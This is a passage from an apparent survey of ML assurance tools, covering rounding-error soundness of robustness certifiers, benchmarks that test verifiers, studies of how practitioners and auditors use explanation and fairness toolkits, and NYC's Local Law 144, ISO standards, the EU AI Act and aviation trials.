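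The new certifier rejected all the known false certificates and certified no inputs on the manipulated networks at the standard radii. On the unmanipulated networks, certified accuracy fell from 95.40% to 95.31% on MNIST and from 79.54% to 79.08% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 27.52%, and to 16.96% without an optional step that tightens the error limits by also running the network at higher precision. The drop was larger on CIFAR-10 because its inputs are large relative to the certified radius, which makes the rounding allowance large compared with L·ε. Network size doesn't explain the drop, since a network with the same architecture lost less than one percentage point on handwritten characters.

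Murray also replaced most of the exact fractions in Gram iteration with floating-point arithmetic and a proven error bound. This cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 bounds from 19 hours to 20 seconds. ERAN, an older verifier, also accounts for rounding, by adding an allowance at each multiplication. ERAN kept 99.6% of its exact-arithmetic certified accuracy on MNIST but only 7.3% on CIFAR-10, in a comparison that favoured it by undercounting its rounding errors.

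A proof assistant checked the theory behind Murray's guarantee, but not the Python program that implements it. The theory assumes standard rounding and doesn't cover many of the specialised routines that run networks on graphics cards. The program certifies nothing for networks that run in float16.

Jia and Rinard consider several ways to deal with rounding errors. Verifying at a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 is easy, but it guarantees nothing because an attacker can enlarge the errors. Exact solvers would need a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which standard libraries don't provide. Restricting weights and activations to coarse steps would let the program round away all numerical error, so the network that runs would be identical to the one verified, but researchers know much less about how to train and verify such networks robustly.

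### Tests and proofs for verifiers

Allowing for rounding doesn't protect against programming mistakes, which can affect honest users too. These mistakes are hard to catch with ordinary benchmarks, because when a verifier reports that a network is robust and no attack finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the report is right.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this problem by using networks that contain known counterexamples. Each network was trained to give wrong answers at a few chosen points and robust, correct answers almost everywhere else, so that attacks would miss the chosen points. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples and covers several architectures, including small vision transformers. It exposed bugs in three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

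The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed a version of this test for the verification contest. Every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so a verifier that reports that a property holds probably has a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues explain. The 2026 version added a residual network, according to Ladner and colleagues. The test is easy to run, but a verifier that passes it may still have bugs that these networks don't trigger.

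*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, which checks the mathematical rules that a certifier uses to pass bounds from one neuron to the next. A developer writes the rules in a small special-purpose language. ProveSound then uses a single symbolic network to represent all the pieces of network to which a rule could apply, so one proof can cover every network. A logic solver searches for a case in which the rule gives a wrong bound.

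If a developer wrote the upper line for ReLU as uz/(u − l) instead of u(z − l)/(u − l), the line would be too low. For an input between −1 and 1, it would give 0.5 at z = 1, where ReLU gives 1. The solver would find this counterexample before anyone relied on the certifier. A successful proof holds for networks with any number of layers, and Singh and colleagues report that it covers layers with millions of parameters.

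ProveSound replaces long handwritten proofs, which only a few experts can write, but it checks a certifier's rules, not the program that implements them. Singh and colleagues consider Dafny unsuitable for existing certifier libraries because the libraries are large and use complex, low-level code. A coding error like GloRo's mishandling of ties could therefore remain in a certifier whose rules ProveSound has verified.

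## How practitioners, auditors and regulators use the tools

A toolkit's output can be correct and still mislead a user who misreads it or never looks at it again. Researchers have watched data scientists work with explanation and fairness toolkits, searched public code for evidence of their use, and interviewed auditors. This research barely covers robustness certifiers.

### Data scientists and explanation charts

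In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and one of two explanation tools. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. Users can plot and read these curves.

The dataset was a version of the Adult census records with deliberate faults, modelled on problems that six other data scientists had described from their daily work. For instance, the researchers set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as programmers sometimes do when ages are missing. The model's predictions then jumped at 38. Each participant answered six questions designed to bring out the problems:

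| Problem | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with the average | 4 |
| One kind of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve a model | 8 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. This figure overstates how much the tools helped, because a data scientist could give the last two answers from general experience. Participants noticed the four faults in the data 11 times out of a possible 44, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and decided it "makes sense". Another trusted SHAP because a publicly available tool "must be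 doing something right".

The jump at 38 resembles the narrow band of savings in which the faulty loan model refuses applicants. A counterfactual search might have exposed the jump by showing that one extra year of age changes the prediction for someone aged 37. But the chart also showed the jump, and people explained it away. They might also explain away a strange counterfactual, but the study didn't test this.

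Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the other half, but rated the explanations as no less reasonable and was just as willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds considered the model more or less ready for use, and only 18% gave it a low rating. Experienced participants were less likely to be misled. People also read the charts of the additive model more accurately than those from SHAP.

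The pattern extends beyond one company and one pair of tools. Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted explanation tools.

### Learning about fairness from a toolkit

Fairness toolkits require more of their users, who must choose a metric before they can interpret it. In *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) compared six toolkits with what practitioners wanted, using a focus group, interviews and an anonymous survey. According to Thirunahari's slides on the paper, they found that the toolkits were hard to learn, gave little guidance on which metric to choose, and were difficult to fit into an existing system. Some overwhelmed users with results, while others oversimplified them.

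*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports on eleven practitioners who thought aloud while using a toolkit, and on a survey, with 21 to 56 answers per question, that tested how general the findings were. Participants copied example code and reshaped their tasks to suit the toolkit. A lender who sets interest rates, for example, might divide the rates into "high" and "low" because a metric requires a yes-or-no decision. The metric would then not detect any gap between groups within the "high" band.

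The most detailed study is *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* by Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), who asked 30 practitioners to develop a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other ten did the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one of the two, and then did a similar task about the use of medical services.

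Before the tutorial, the ten newcomers did not readily think about fairness. Afterwards, they compared fairness metrics, weighed them against accuracy and considered ways to reduce gaps between groups. The interviewers also contributed to this change, since participants said that the discussion had raised their awareness more than the software had.

Many participants also computed every metric the toolkits offered without asking what it meant, then accepted the model once some figure, often an arbitrary one, looked good enough. Six of the ten newcomers did this, as did four of nine people with moderate experience and two of eleven with a lot. Experience probably helps, but the groups are small. If it made no difference, a gap between newcomers and experts at least this large would still arise about 6% of the time.

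How participants had learned also seemed to affect how they chose metrics. The seven who were in contact with researchers and the three who had worked in interdisciplinary teams all chose metrics to suit the case, while half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at all the metrics. Only 20% of participants mentioned that later patients might differ from those in the training data, a risk that group metrics computed on old records can't detect.

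One participant said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox". The sample may understate how common this attitude is. Participants were unpaid volunteers, some recruited through the toolkits' online communities, and were probably more interested in fairness than most employees who have to produce a fairness figure.

### Traces in public code

In *Fairness Set and Forgotten* (2025), Cannavale, Voria and colleagues searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for projects that import one of seven fairness toolkits. This let them study how the toolkits are used without relying on interviews, in which people know they are being observed. They found 1,096 projects. A quarter reproduced experiments from research papers, and nearly another quarter were course materials, demonstrations or university experiments. After removing these, other unsuitable projects and duplicates,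 they had 20 projects that applied machine learning to a practical problem.

In those 20, developers mostly used the toolkits to measure fairness. They added a few metrics early and seldom changed them afterwards. Methods for reducing bias were rare, appeared later and soon disappeared.

The number of serious users may be lower still. Ten of the 20 projects began and ended between September and December 2024, and two of those have the same course number in their names, which suggests student work. Only one project, the model-serving platform KServe, has more than two "stars", GitHub's mark of approval. The short lifespans also weaken the "set and forgotten" finding, because developers have little occasion to revisit a metric in a project that lasts ten weeks. The search covered only public projects, so it cannot show how companies use the tools in their private code.

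Other recent work also reports limited use of the tools. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners, who found definitions of fairness hard to interpret and had few tools suited to industry. *Bita* (2025) lists broken dependencies, sparse documentation and a reliance on benchmark datasets among the obstacles to use. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) identified 50 fairness projects on GitHub and found that some are much better maintained than others.

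### Auditors and the access they depend on

Auditors come from outside the team that built a model, and often from outside the company. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 people who build or use them, at 24 organisations in North America and Europe. The study's definition of "tool" includes checklists and statements of principle.

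The tools cluster at two stages of an audit: 184 help auditors set standards, and 116 analyse a model's performance. Only 43 help to discover harms, 13 to campaign for changes and 2 to communicate results. A tool can count at more than one stage. Of the performance tools, 63 concern accuracy or safety, 33 explanation and 27 fairness. Two of the examples, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, are best known for running attacks, which give auditors upper bounds on the robustness radius. Ojewale and colleagues don't report any auditor using a certificate.

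SHAP was the most popular performance tool on GitHub, and official guidance often suggests such tools. One auditor at a start-up was not convinced that their methods were valid, and another pointed out that changing inputs one by one can produce profiles of people who don't exist. Ojewale and colleagues also cite a survey of 152 auditors in which 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit.

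Difficulty getting data was among the most frequent complaints. For-profit companies had built three-quarters of the tools that give auditors controlled access to a model or its data. One auditor said that those who get access are "usually the people who are willing to say nice things". Platforms often ask applicants to explain beforehand what they intend to test. Auditors who collect data on their own keep their independence but risk legal trouble. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising with data users had donated.

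Studies have shown that a model's owner can make explanation, counterfactual and fairness reports look good. An auditor therefore can't treat a good result as strong evidence if the owner supplied the report or only allowed queries through a channel set aside for audits.

How much an auditor can recover depends on the kind of evidence:

- The auditor can check a counterfactual by running the model, but the owner may have held back a closer one, so the auditor also needs to run a separate search.
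- A fairness ratio is only as good as the list of decisions behind it. The auditor should draw the sample from the full records, since an owner could leave out the worst months.
- For a certificate, the auditor can run the certifier again. This proves something about the file of weights the owner supplied, which may not be the model that customers face.

Sending test cases through the same channel as real applications helps with all three, because the owner can't easily tell which applications to treat differently. This method also exposes auditors to the greatest legal risk.

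### New York's audit law for hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias on a single metric, and to publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to mandate published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The paper calls the audits "disparate impact audits" because they measure only one kind of bias, for race and gender.

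The auditor computes an impact ratio for each sex category, each race or ethnicity category, and each combination of the two. The ratio is a category's selection rate divided by the rate of the category with the highest one. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a low ratio may keep using its tool as long as it publishes the figure.

Some tools only score applicants and leave the selection to a recruiter. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can hide a large difference in selection rates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the recruiter interviews the ten highest scorers and nine are men, the selection rates are 9% for men and 1% for women, a ratio of 0.11.

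Like other group metrics, these ratios do not measure robustness, and the audit does not require running the tool on altered applications. The law also leaves out age and disability, although researchers have found that hiring tools can disadvantage disabled applicants.

For *Null Compliance*, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge this for themselves. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring its duty. The paper's title refers to this uncertainty.

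The 18 published reports may not be typical either. An employer whose tool produced a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published ratios could be better than those of hiring tools in general.

Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the agency in charge, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and checked compliance. The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, whereas the agency had found one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,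 NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the agency did little proactive enforcement and reviewed bias audits inadequately, but accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

These findings concern only whether employers follow the law. Judging whether the audits have made hiring any fairer would require selection rates from before and after the law took effect, and most employers publish none.

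### Certificates in standards, law and aviation

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the standard that deals most directly with certificates. It describes how to select and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Formal methods are mathematical proof techniques, and they include deterministic certifiers. Like other ISO standards, the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Users still have to decide which input changes matter and how large a radius is enough.

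Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants are generally high-risk, so the article would apply to the lender in the running example. It lists adversarial examples and poisoned training data among the attacks that providers must guard against where appropriate. But it doesn't specify a norm, radius or method of proof, and it allows providers to pursue robustness through backup systems. A provider could therefore support a claim of robustness with certificates, with tests in which attacks failed, or with neither.

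Technical standards are supposed to make the duty more precise, and a company that follows the officially recognised ones is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies fell behind schedule in writing them. The Act originally set most high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and hiring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

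Aviation, an industry that already has to justify its software in detail before an aircraft flies, has gone further in trying out proofs. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint study of formal methods for machine learning. Their test case was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Among other properties, they examined whether small changes in the sensor readings could shift the estimate too far. The study was a trial to inform future guidance. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, on which researchers have tested verifiers since 2017, are also research prototypes.

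No operator of a deployed system, in aviation or elsewhere, seems to have published certification results. The evidence for certificates therefore comes from benchmarks and trials, and nobody has shown publicly how often a system in service would have to reject an input because it could not certify the decision.
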